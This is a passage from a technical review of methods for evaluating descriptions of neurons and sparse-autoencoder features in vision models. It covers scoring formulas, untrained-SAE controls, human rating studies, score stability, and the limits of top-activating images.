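| Car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
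| Boat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Pet" is right, "dog" is too narrow and "animal" is too broad. If the neuron counts as active on its top two images, five common formulas give these scores:

| Formula | "Pet" | "Dog" | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of active images that fit the description) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision (share of fitting images that are active) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
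| IoU | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Recall can't separate "pet" from "animal", because it uses only the images on which the neuron is active, and every pet is an animal. The bear and the flamingo are Type I errors, which a row of top-activating images doesn't show. When people rate whether a description fits such a row, they are measuring recall. The CLIP score has the same limitation. CLIP may place a photograph of a dog closer to "pet" than to "animal", but that depends on how well the words suit the photograph, not on how the neuron responds to bears.

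NeuronEval's two tests make the same changes at random. The Missing Labels Test starts from the correct labels and changes each 1 to 0 with probability one half. Applied to the "pet" column, a typical run removes one of the two labels and produces the "dog" column. Correlation drops from 0.99 to 0.65, as it should, but precision stays at 1.00. The Extra Labels Test adds 1s to random images until there are about twice as many 1s. If those images were the bear and the flamingo, the test would produce the "animal" column, where IoU drops to 0.50 and recall doesn't change.

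A formula succeeds on a neuron if its score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. It passes if it succeeds on more than 90 percent of neurons in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The table shows the percentage of real neurons on which each formula succeeded.

| Formula | Labels removed | Labels added | Result |
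|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | Pass |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | 95.6 | 99.5 | Pass |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 93.7 | 99.8 | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | Pass |
| AUPRC with the two lists swapped | 99.2 | 95.6 | Borderline |
| WPMI (similar to CLIP-Dissect's SoftWPMI) | 95.9 | 58.8 | Borderline |
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | Fail |
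| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 | Fail |
| AUC with the two lists swapped | 95.0 | 59.2 | Fail |
| Correlation, half top and half random images | 87.8 | 60.3 | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | Fail |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8 | 100.0 | Fail |
| Mean difference | 59.8 | 99.3 | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy with the two lists swapped | 64.2 | 99.5 | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | Fail |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1 | 49.2 | Fail |
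| Spearman correlation, half top and half random images | 80.0 | 59.8 | Fail |

Most of the failures occur because the things neurons respond to are rare. With eight images, CoSy's AUC dropped from 1.00 to 0.93 for "dog". Suppose a probe set of 10,000 images contains five dogs and five cats, the neuron responds equally to all ten, and everything else activates it less. Each dog then beats 9,990 of the 9,995 non-dog images and ties with the five cats, so "dog" gets a nearly perfect AUC of 0.99975 even though it misses half of what the neuron detects. IoU is still 0.5. Rarity affects accuracy and Spearman correlation even more, because they depend mostly on the many images that neither fit the description nor activate the neuron.

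Some common shortcuts also fail these tests. To save effort, an evaluator may use half top-activating and half random images, as Chiaburu and colleagues did when they predicted activations from captions. Correlation passes on a uniform sample but fails on this one. If a concept appears in 0.2 percent of images, doubling its labels adds the label to only about one in 500 of the other images, and a sample of 25 random images will miss all of these 95 percent of the time. The test would still detect a far broader description, such as "outdoor scene". IoU passes when computed over the whole probe set, but the overlap score uses only top-activating images, so it also misses images that show the described thing but don't activate the component.

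Generated images have the opposite problem. CoSy treats its generated images as fitting the description and all control images as not fitting it, although some of the controls probably do. Its labels are therefore incomplete, so a formula that ignores missing labels is a sensible choice, but the score then favours descriptions that are too specific. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest either measuring precision on generated images and recall on real ones, then combining the two, or having another model label every image.

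A further experiment tested each formula on neurons with known concepts, such as final-layer neurons, by scoring them against correct and incorrect descriptions. Each formula received a number that is 1 if every correct neuron-description pair outscores every incorrect one and close to 0 for guessing. Correlation did best (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84) and IoU (0.81). CoSy's AUC reached 0.76, recall 0.67, and correlation on half top-activating and half random images 0.66. Unlike correlation, cosine similarity has the weakness of changing when the same constant is added to all of a neuron's activations.

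Final-layer neurons may not be typical, and Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing the two tests necessary but not sufficient. The tests also assume correct labels. A good formula will still give bad results if the judge supplying the labels can't distinguish red roofs from white ones.

### Untrained and random controls

Scores for whole SAEs need to be tested on a different kind of known case, an SAE with random weights. It has learned nothing, so a score meant to reflect what training achieved should be clearly lower for it than for a trained SAE. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues applied this control to several scores, including two of their own, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026).

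Their first score measures how well SAE features match human annotations. They used the CUB bird photographs, which have labels for 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs of four types on whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2, with between 128 and 4,096 features. For each attribute, they looked for the feature whose active images best coincide with the labelled ones, as measured by F1:

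$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

An SAE often splits one concept among several features, so the researchers also matched attributes to small groups of features. Their algorithm picks a feature, removes the labelled images it covers, picks the feature that best fits the remaining images, and stops when adding another no longer improves the group's F1. The best version gives priority to features that rarely activate without the attribute and allows up to three per group.

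Suppose six images show a striped breast. One feature is active on four of them and on nothing else, for an F1 of 0.80. A second is active on the other two and on one plain-breasted bird, for an F1 of 0.44. Together they cover all six images with one error, for an F1 of 12/13 = 0.92. For every type of SAE, groups of features matched the annotations better than single features did.

A larger SAE has more features, so it will contain better matches by chance. For this reason, the matching scores of untrained SAEs rose steadily with size. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of an untrained SAE when they compared SAEs of different sizes.

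A feature can still match a concept well because it responds to something that often appears with that concept. In one SAE, the four top-activating images for the feature that matched "sports ball" were all related to tennis, and one had no visible ball. To test for this, the researchers used an image generator, Flux 2, to make pairs of images that differ in a single respect. For birds, it changed one attribute, such as making a solid breast pattern spotted, and kept the bird, its pose and the background the same. For COCO, it removed one kind of object from the scene.

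These edits often went wrong. Of 9,000 COCO pairs, 2,534 made it into the final set, and a person checked each of them. Of 3,063 bird pairs, 2,933 remained, but people reviewed only those an automatic classifier had flagged. When the researchers checked a sample of the unflagged pairs, they rejected about one in ten.

The second score, called TAPAScore, measures how the matched features respond to the edits. A group of features counts as on if at least one of them is active. For each pair, the change is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. The score is

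$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change for the attribute that the edit adds and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the average for the one it removes. Suppose the features for the added attribute switch on in 40 percent of pairs and off in 5 percent, while those for the removed attribute switch off in 30 percent and on in 5 percent. The score is then 0.35 − (−0.25) = 0.60. The maximum is 2 for birds but only 1 for COCO, where the edits add nothing, so the two datasets' scores aren't comparable.

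The researchers compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations:

| Score | Untrained SAE | Random activations |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | Clearly lower than trained | Clearly lower than trained |
| TAPAScore | Near zero | Near zero |
| Monosemanticity Score | Little difference | Little difference |
| FMS (how well a trained predictor can relate features to attributes) | Little difference on birds | Little difference on birds |
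| CKNNA (whether images keep the same neighbours) | Higher than trained | Lower than trained |

Only the matching score and TAPAScore passed on both datasets. The result for the Monosemanticity Score fits the earlier finding that SAEs with a frozen random decoder get most of the benefit of trained ones on satellite images. A random direction in CLIP's space still groups similar images to some extent, because CLIP already places them near each other. But this doesn't explain why random activations scored about the same.

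Klotz and colleagues averaged the Monosemanticity Score over all of an SAE's features, and they acknowledge that it was not designed for this. Pach and colleagues' comparison of the score with human judgments suggests that it may still identify the clearest individual features. But a high average is not evidence that training produced interpretable features unless the evaluator also reports the average for an untrained SAE.

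The two scores that passed the control sometimes rank SAE sizes differently. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors for birds, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. On COCO, the matching score rose with size for all four SAE types and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 features. Beyond that point, TAPAScore declined for three of the types, though for one of them only at 4,096 features. So a larger SAE can match the annotations better but respond worse when the annotated property changes. An evaluator who used only the matching score would choose an SAE that is too large.

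The decline was milder with DINOv2, and for one SAE type, Matryoshka, TAPAScore on birds kept improving up to the largest size. Across all the SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors, the two scores were positively correlated for birds but not for COCO.

A high TAPAScore could also come from features that react to any edit at all. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues measured how often features switched on or off when an edit was supposed to leave their matched attributes unchanged. This happened in 12 percent of cases on COCO and 21 percent on birds. They consider these rates low, although 21 percent is a fair amount for features that should not have changed. Some of these changes may come from faulty edits.

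Both scores depend on the annotations. A feature for something nobody labelled can't match anything, which was also the weakness of *Network Dissection*. The labels contain mistakes too. The top images for "striped breast" included a bird with visible stripes but no such label, and the features matched to "orange upperparts" also responded to birds that were orange underneath.

### Comparing the score with people

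Human ratings can show whether a judge's labels are right, but most rating studies use only top-activating images, so they measure recall. Some are very small, such as the comparison of Gemma with 16 people on two SAE features. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) aims instead to use human ratings to measure correlation over a whole probe set.

Paying three raters to label 50,000 images would cost about $600 per description, which is too expensive for a study that needs hundreds of descriptions. Rating a random sample doesn't work well either when few images fit the description. If 50 of the 50,000 fit, a random sample of 180 has only a 16 percent chance of containing any of them.

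The researchers' solution is importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and corrects for this afterwards. The correlation is an average, over all images, of the product of two standardised numbers, the activation $\bar a(x)$ and the label $\bar c(x)$. Images where this product is large, positive or negative, matter most. The labels aren't known in advance, so SigLIP provides rough guesses $\hat c(x)$, and the probability of showing image $x$ to raters is

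$$q(x)=0.8\,\frac{|\bar a(x)\,\hat c(x)|}{\sum_{x'}|\bar a(x')\,\hat c(x')|}+0.2\,\frac{1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of images. Each rated image then counts in proportion to $1/(N q(x))$. An image that is 100 times as likely to appear as under random sampling gets a hundredth of the weight, so SigLIP's guesses affect how precise the estimate is but don't bias it. The second term ensures that every image has some chance of appearing. This method needed about 13 times fewer images for the same accuracy.

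Raters also make mistakes, and those the study recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk were wrong about 23 percent of the time. A majority vote of three such raters is wrong 13 percent of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If ten of 1,000 random images fit the description, the vote would accept about nine of them, along with about 133 images that don't fit.

Bayesian pooling takes into account how likely the image was to fit in the first place. If that prior probability is $\pi$, and $y$ raters say yes and $n$ say no, the probability that the image fits is

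$$\frac{0.77^{y}\,0.23^{n}\,\pi}{0.77^{y}\,0.23^{n}\,\pi+0.23^{y}\,0.77^{n}\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The prior can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP. With a prior of 0.05, two votes out of three give a probability of 0.15, and three out of three give 0.66. With a SigLIP prior of 0.9, two votes out of three give 0.97. Pooling cut the number of ratings needed per image to about a third.

Together, the two techniques cut the estimated cost of the study about 40-fold, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. An earlier preprint, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), had put the saving at 150-fold, from $108,000 to $720. It estimated the raters' error rate at 13 percent from a test on five neurons. The published version tested ten neurons and found an error rate of 23 percent. It also used 180 images per description instead of 90, and three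 raters instead of two.

The study compared five description methods on 100 neurons each from a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. One of the methods, MAIA, is a language-model agent that can look at a neuron's top-activating images and generate or edit images to test its ideas. Linear explanations could use only one concept per neuron, to make the comparison fair. The table gives average correlations with three sources of labels. (For most methods, the figures for SigLIP alone cover every neuron in the layer.)

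| Method | ResNet-50: SigLIP | ResNet-50: people | ResNet-50: both | ViT-B/16: SigLIP | ViT-B/16: people | ViT-B/16: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations | 0.241 | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.297 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.185 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.134 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.150 | 0.056 | 0.126 |
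| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.105 | 0.069 | 0.090 |

Averaged over the two models, the ranking with both sources of labels is, from best to worst, linear explanations, CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes the first place to linear explanations being the only ones fitted to the neuron's full range of activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which are based on language models, tend to describe only the highest activations, and their quality varies more from neuron to neuron. None of the methods did well, as even the best had a correlation of only about 0.2.

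Human raters and SigLIP agree on the top two methods, but the size of the winner's lead comes largely from SigLIP. For ViT-B/16, combining human ratings with SigLIP's prior gives the same order as SigLIP alone, though the prior builds in some of that agreement. With human ratings alone, MAIA drops from third to last, although the bottom three are too close together to rank reliably. Linear explanations, which also choose their concepts with a SigLIP model, lead CLIP-Dissect by 0.088 with the prior and 0.009 without it. Without the prior, that lead isn't statistically significant for either network.

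In a test on the ten neurons with known labels, SigLIP alone had only about 15 percent more error than the human study. SigLIP is therefore a reasonable substitute when money is short, at least for concepts like these. They are ImageNet categories, which SigLIP recognises well, so the test can't show how it would do on textures or fine details.

Human ratings are also limited by how well the raters agree and how much they know. Fleiss's kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.40 for the crowdworkers on the ten test neurons and 0.77 when three of the researchers rated a sample of the same material. In the main study it fell to between 0.19 and 0.27. Pooling ratings can correct for carelessness but not for lack of knowledge, so a study of features from medical scans would need doctors as raters. If most raters can't tell one species of heron from another, they will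 reject correct labels as often as wrong ones. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* warns that such studies may favour simple descriptions over those that require expertise.

### Changing the set-up

A score may pass the known cases and match human judgments on average, yet change when the evaluator repeats the procedure with different examples or a different model. The most thorough study of this problem in this report, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), concerns language models, not vision models. It scored SAE features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using one model to describe each feature and another to test the description.

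They used four scores. Simulation and detection predict a feature's activations from its description, word by word in simulation and for whole passages in detection. Fuzzing asks whether the marked words in a passage are ones that activate the feature. Purity measures whether high activations occur only with the described concept. The researchers then varied one part of the procedure at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC):

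$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's score across repetitions. If these are 0.01 and 0.03, the ICC is 0.25, so only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between features. Values below 0.5 count as poor. Estimates can be slightly negative when there is no consistency. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

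| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

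Rewording a description had little effect on scores, except in fuzzing, but drawing new examples from the same texts made every score unreliable. Some of the variation between collections of texts may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code will rarely activate on an encyclopaedia. But scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less plausible.

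For Pythia, the average hid the problem because the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across all four collections while individual features moved up and down the ranking. With simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random lists would, which for 250 features is less than one shared feature on average. Someone who picks the "most interpretable" features for closer study could therefore get an almost entirely different set each time. The descriptions remained similar in meaning, so comparing their wording would not have revealed this.

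Differences between SAE types, which such scores are often used to compare, were relatively small. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the SAE type for less than 7 percent. The SAE type accounted for at most 11 percent, in a case where the collection of texts accounted for 50 percent.

Van der Ben and colleagues tested one layer per model, used the same model as judge throughout and had at most 267 features per condition, so their percentages are approximate. Scores for vision models may be more or less stable than theirs, but they show signs of the same sensitivity. CLIP-Dissect's accuracy dropped with a different probe set, and Gu and colleagues got different results for two samples of features.

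The check van der Ben and colleagues propose would also work for images. The evaluator repeats the whole procedure with several random draws, then calculates the ICC and the overlap between the lists of best features. If the ICC is below 0.5, or the overlap is less than twice what chance would produce, the evaluator shouldn't use the scores to compare SAEs or select features. The researchers also ask authors to report the dataset, the sampling method, the number of draws, the model that wrote the descriptions and at least one measure of stability.

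*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar check for the descriptions themselves. The evaluator makes several new probe sets by sampling images from the original with replacement, so some images repeat and others are left out. The evaluator then runs the description method on each set. If seven of ten runs return "sheep" and three return "countryside", the answer is "sheep" with a stability of 0.7. A stable description can still be wrong, because resampling preserves any regular association in the original probe set, such as the one between sheep and wire fences.

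## What top-activating images leave out

A judge that never misread an image could describe a component's top-activating images exactly and accept only descriptions that fit them. Several things about the component would still be unproved, because the evidence for them lies outside those images.

### Things that appear together

A feature that responds to branches may have top-activating images that all contain birds, because many photographs that include branches are photographs of birds. A perfect judge would report a bird on a branch in every image, but couldn't tell from the images which of the two activates the feature.

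Ferrando and colleagues found a feature like this. A VLM that saw its top-activating images described it as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." The researchers call this kind of error contextual bias. Steering avoids photographs altogether: at one layer of the encoder, the researchers added the feature's direction $w$ to the blank white image's vector $h_p$ at every position:

$$h'_p=h_p+\alpha w.$$

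They chose the strength $\alpha$ using a separate set of 500 features. The rest of the VLM then ran as usual and completed a sentence about the "highlighted element" in the image. For this feature, it described a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries and did not mention a bird. A hybrid method, which shows the VLM the top-activating images while adding the direction to their vectors, produced "Flowering tree branch."

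The researchers compared the three methods on SAEs with 8,192 features, trained on the middle layers of the image encoders in Gemma 3 and InternVL3. In addition to computing the overlap and CLIP scores, they generated images from each description and measured the feature's average activation and the AUC against real images. In the two methods that use top-activating images, the VLM received the images either with inactive patches blacked out or with heatmaps.

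| Encoder and method | Images shown to the VLM | Overlap | AUC | Activation on generated images | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, steering | Blank | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| Gemma 3, top images | Blacked out | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3, top images | Heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.187 |
| Gemma 3, hybrid | Blacked out | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.193 |
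| Gemma 3, hybrid | Heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.189 |
| InternVL3, steering | Blank | 0.220 | 0.655 | 0.141 | 0.191 |
| InternVL3, top images | Blacked out | 0.224 | 0.768 | 0.187 | 0.199 |
| InternVL3, top images | Heatmaps | 0.201 | 0.775 | 0.183 | 0.187 |
| InternVL3, hybrid | Blacked out | 0.228 | 0.823 | 0.254 | 0.199 |
| InternVL3, hybrid | Heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.833 | 0.252 | 0.191 |

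The hybrid does best on generated images by a clear margin. Ferrando and colleagues say it is best on every measure, but steering by itself has a higher overlap score than the hybrid with heatmaps. In a later layer of Gemma 3's encoder, steering has the highest overlap score (0.204, against at most 0.196 for the other methods).

Steering may do relatively well on overlap because that score can penalise contextual bias. Suppose a feature responds to branches but its description mentions a bird. The segmentation model can mark the bird, where the feature is inactive. Tests with generated images are less likely to catch this error, because a picture of a bird perched on a branch contains a branch, so it will activate the feature and give the wrong description a good AUC.

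Contextual bias appeared in both encoders among the 300 features where the overlap scores of steering and top images differed most. The table shows the percentage of these 300 features that steering described as background and another method described as an animal.

| Encoder | Images shown to the VLM | Top images | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Inactive patches blacked out | 23 (7.7%) | 12 (4.0%) |
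| Gemma 3 | Heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 116 (38.7%) |
| InternVL3 | Inactive patches blacked out | 19 (6.3%) | 13 (4.3%) |
| InternVL3 | Heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 117 (39.0%) |

For Gemma 3 with heatmaps, the paper gives a count of 125 features and a rate of 47.7 percent, but that rate would require 143 features. The count could be the mistake, since the paper repeats 47.7 percent in its text. Either way, blacking out the inactive patches removes most of these errors, while adding steering to heatmaps removes very few.

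The percentages don't estimate how common contextual bias is among all features, because the researchers chose the 300 features for their disagreement. The 125 features make up 1.6 percent of the 7,690 working features in Gemma 3's SAE, and nobody counted the cases among the rest. The comparison also can't detect the opposite error, in which steering produces a description of background for a feature that actually represents an animal.

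Steering does make errors of its own. With no feature added, Gemma 3 27B described the white image as a stylised bird in flight, though the 4B and 12B versions correctly described a blank space. Most steering descriptions do depend on the feature, however. When the researchers added random directions instead, the average activation on generated images fell from 0.353 to 0.008 and the AUC from 0.69 to 0.44. (The CLIP score barely moved, from 0.186 to 0.179.)

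Steering intervenes on the component, so it shows how the language model describes the feature's direction, but not what in a photograph activates the feature. Agreement between steering and top-activating images is therefore useful. Descriptions from top-activating images scored better on generated images when they resembled the steering descriptions of the same features.

### Lower activations

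A judge can be right about every top-activating image and still miss most of what a component does. For example, Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron that responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower levels to dogs. They contrast it with a neuron from the same part of the network that responds to birds throughout its range, although the kinds of bird change with the level of activation. The top-activating images alone would not show that "birds" still describes the second neuron at lower levels, while "snow" no longer describes the first.

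Oikarinen and Weng set neurons to zero and found that a neuron's top images also account for little of its effect on the network. The top 15 images, the number MILAN uses, account for only 0.26 percent of the average neuron's effect, although each accounts for about nine times as much as an average image. The share is even smaller in early layers. The top 100 images account for 2.0 percent of the effect in the network's last block but only 0.3 percent in its first layer.

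These figures may understate the importance of the top images. Setting a neuron to zero also removes its usual level of activation, which can disturb the network even on images that the neuron does not particularly respond to. Replacing the activation with its average would avoid this and probably give the top images a larger share.

One remedy is to describe each activation level separately. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) group a neuron's non-zero activations by strength. For each group, they search for the logical combination of labelled concepts, such as "A or B" or "A and not B", whose labelled regions have the highest IoU with the regions active at that level. High and low activations matched different categories of label, so a layer that looks uninterpretable at its highest activations may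 be interpretable at lower ones, or the reverse.

These fuller descriptions are harder to read. Oikarinen and Weng object that describing five ranges can take 15 concepts per neuron, which interact in complicated ways. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation.

### Things whose absence matters

Some components respond more strongly when a particular concept is absent. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron that helps a model recognise Irish setters might respond to setters and be suppressed by the features of spaniels.

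A neuron can be excited by Irish setters and inhibited by spaniels if it has a positive weight on a setter detector in the layer below and a negative weight on a spaniel detector. If the weights are 1 and −1, an image with a setter signal of 5 and no spaniel signal gives an activation of 5. Adding a spaniel signal of 4 would lower it to 1. The top-activating images will therefore show setters without spaniels, and a perfect judge will say "Irish setter". Spaniels rarely appear in these images because they lower the activation, and a judge can't infer their role from their absence because the images also lack cars, kitchens and nearly everything else.

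Hesse and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network trained to detect whether an image contains a green pixel. Every image also had 8 to 12 pixels in mixtures of red and blue, which didn't help with the task. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight for red and blue and a negative weight for green. Its most activating patches show red and blue pixels, and the green pixel appears only in the least activating patches. A judge would describe the most activating patches correctly without learning what the output detects.

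The researchers then looked for the same effect in three models trained on ImageNet. For each channel or neuron in the last layer, they took the 100 top-activating images, pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a corner and measured the activation again. They measured it before the activation function, which in many networks sets negative values to zero. The table gives the averages.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
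|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random ones in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most components encode absences, which is true under their broad definition. They chose the patches each component responded to least, so one would expect these patches to lower its activation more than random ones do. The result doesn't show that the network uses the difference.

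In a more informative experiment, researchers took images that ResNet-50 classified correctly, found the most important channel for each, and pasted the eight patches that activate that channel least around the image's border. This changed 84 percent of the predictions, compared with 8 percent for random patches. However, the patches can also change a prediction by adding evidence for another class, as a patch showing a spaniel does for "spaniel". When the researchers blocked all increases in activation, so that the patches could only suppress, the least activating patches changed 8.2 percent of predictions and random patches changed 3.5 percent. Suppression does affect predictions, but far less than the first result suggests.

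Overlooking an absence can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a model on images of skin lesions in which every benign case had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant case did. A standard correction discouraged the model from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. But the model still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy, and when the researchers added patches to the images of malignant lesions, it recognised only 17 percent of them. Correcting for the absence as well raised this to 43 percent.

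An evaluator can look for encoded absences by examining the images with the lowest activations. This is harder for SAE features, because their activation is exactly zero on most images. An image that suppresses the feature looks the same as one that lacks what activates it, unless the evaluator uses the values before the SAE sets them to zero.

### What the probe set contains

The highest and lowest activations both come from the probe set, so neither can show a response to something the set lacks. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the choice of images matters. It used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons in a scene classifier twice, once with 19,733 images from the ADE20k dataset and once with 10,103 from Pascal.

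Sixty of the neurons had very different labels in the two collections. Neuron 239, for instance, was labeled "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Such a neuron usually didn't count as a detector of both concepts, because its score for the other collection's concept was below the threshold of 0.04.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the collections have different lists of labels. A perfect judge free to use any words would avoid that problem but would still depend on the images in each collection. Dogs appear in 12.0 percent of the Pascal images and 0.5 percent of the ADE20k images, or about 1,200 images against 100. A neuron that responds moderately to dogs is therefore much more likely to have them among its top-activating images in Pascal.

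A larger probe set reduces errors due to chance. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* calculates how far a score on the probe set can be from its true value in the population that the images come from. For AUC, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of images and $\rho$ is the share that show the concept. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, an evaluator needs about 3,000 images if half of them show the concept and about 740,000 if one in 1,000 does. These are worst-case figures, and the error will often be smaller in practice. But they show why a probe set can be large enough for common concepts and far too small for rare ones.

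The guarantee applies only to the population from which the images were independently drawn. The paper gives the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that appears to represent lung opacity but responds to a hospital's markings. If all the X-rays with opacity came from that hospital, adding more X-rays from the same source would never expose the mistake.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the model's training data. Such a set is more likely to contain what the components learned to detect, but it also preserves coincidences in the training data. If birds usually sit on branches in the training photographs, they will in the probe set too. To tell whether a component detects birds or branches, the evaluator has to add photographs of bare branches and of birds in other places.

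### Where a feature is active and what activates it

In a transformer, attention moves information between positions, so something in one part of an image can activate a feature in another part. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) give the example of a CLIP feature they named "Despair". In one image, the feature was most active on a patch of background floor, but mainly because of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. According to the researchers, the feature is active only when an image contains both spilled pills and a frowning face. Even a perfect judge would report a floor and miss the pills and the face if it looked only at the active patch.

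The Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE) method starts from a feature's activation at one position and works backwards through the SAE's encoder and the transformer, scoring each image patch for its contribution to that activation. The resulting map, called the effective receptive field, estimates which parts of the image made the feature active, while the ordinary activation map shows where the feature is active.

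To check the estimates, Han and colleagues inserted patches of the original image into a blank one, most important first. If the estimates are right, the feature's activation should recover quickly. It recovered faster when they ordered the patches by contribution than by activation. The difference was large overall, and even features that were active in the expected place showed a modest gain.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those whose active patches didn't match the patches that drove them. Such features were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14 percent. Many were abstract, such as "three" and "knight in armour". The researchers acknowledge that these judgments are subjective. The first 100 features may also be unusual, because the SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which encourage the earliest features to capture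 the broadest patterns.

These mismatches complicate the fix for contextual bias. Blacking out the inactive patches stopped most of the errors in which a VLM described a background feature as an animal. But for the "Despair" feature, the same step could hide the pills and leave the floor visible. An evaluator could instead black out the patches with low contributions, which would keep the evidence visible regardless of where the feature is active.

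Inserting patches can also show whether the feature in the branch and bird example needs the bird. If the branch patches alone restore the activation, it doesn't. But the test can't show which property of a patch matters, since a pill, for example, is also small, round and pale. Pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, like those Klotz and colleagues generated, are better suited to that question.

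### The case for top-activating images

Top-activating images are still useful despite these gaps. Finding them takes little compute because a single pass through the probe set covers every component. Ferrando and colleagues point out that steering needs no probe set, but for an SAE with 8,192 features, a pass through 50,000 images works out to only about six images per feature. The evaluator needs the same activations for most of the scores anyway.

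Top-activating images are also easy to read. In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people who saw example images predicted a model's output correctly 60.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.8 percent for people who saw explanations using eight named concepts. Results varied so widely between participants that the difference means little. The study concerned a model's predictions rather than single components, but it suggests that turning pictures into words doesn't necessarily make them more useful.

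In the paired tests by Gu and colleagues, top-activating images also beat written descriptions, and they usually worked best when combined with low-activation images and edited reconstructions.

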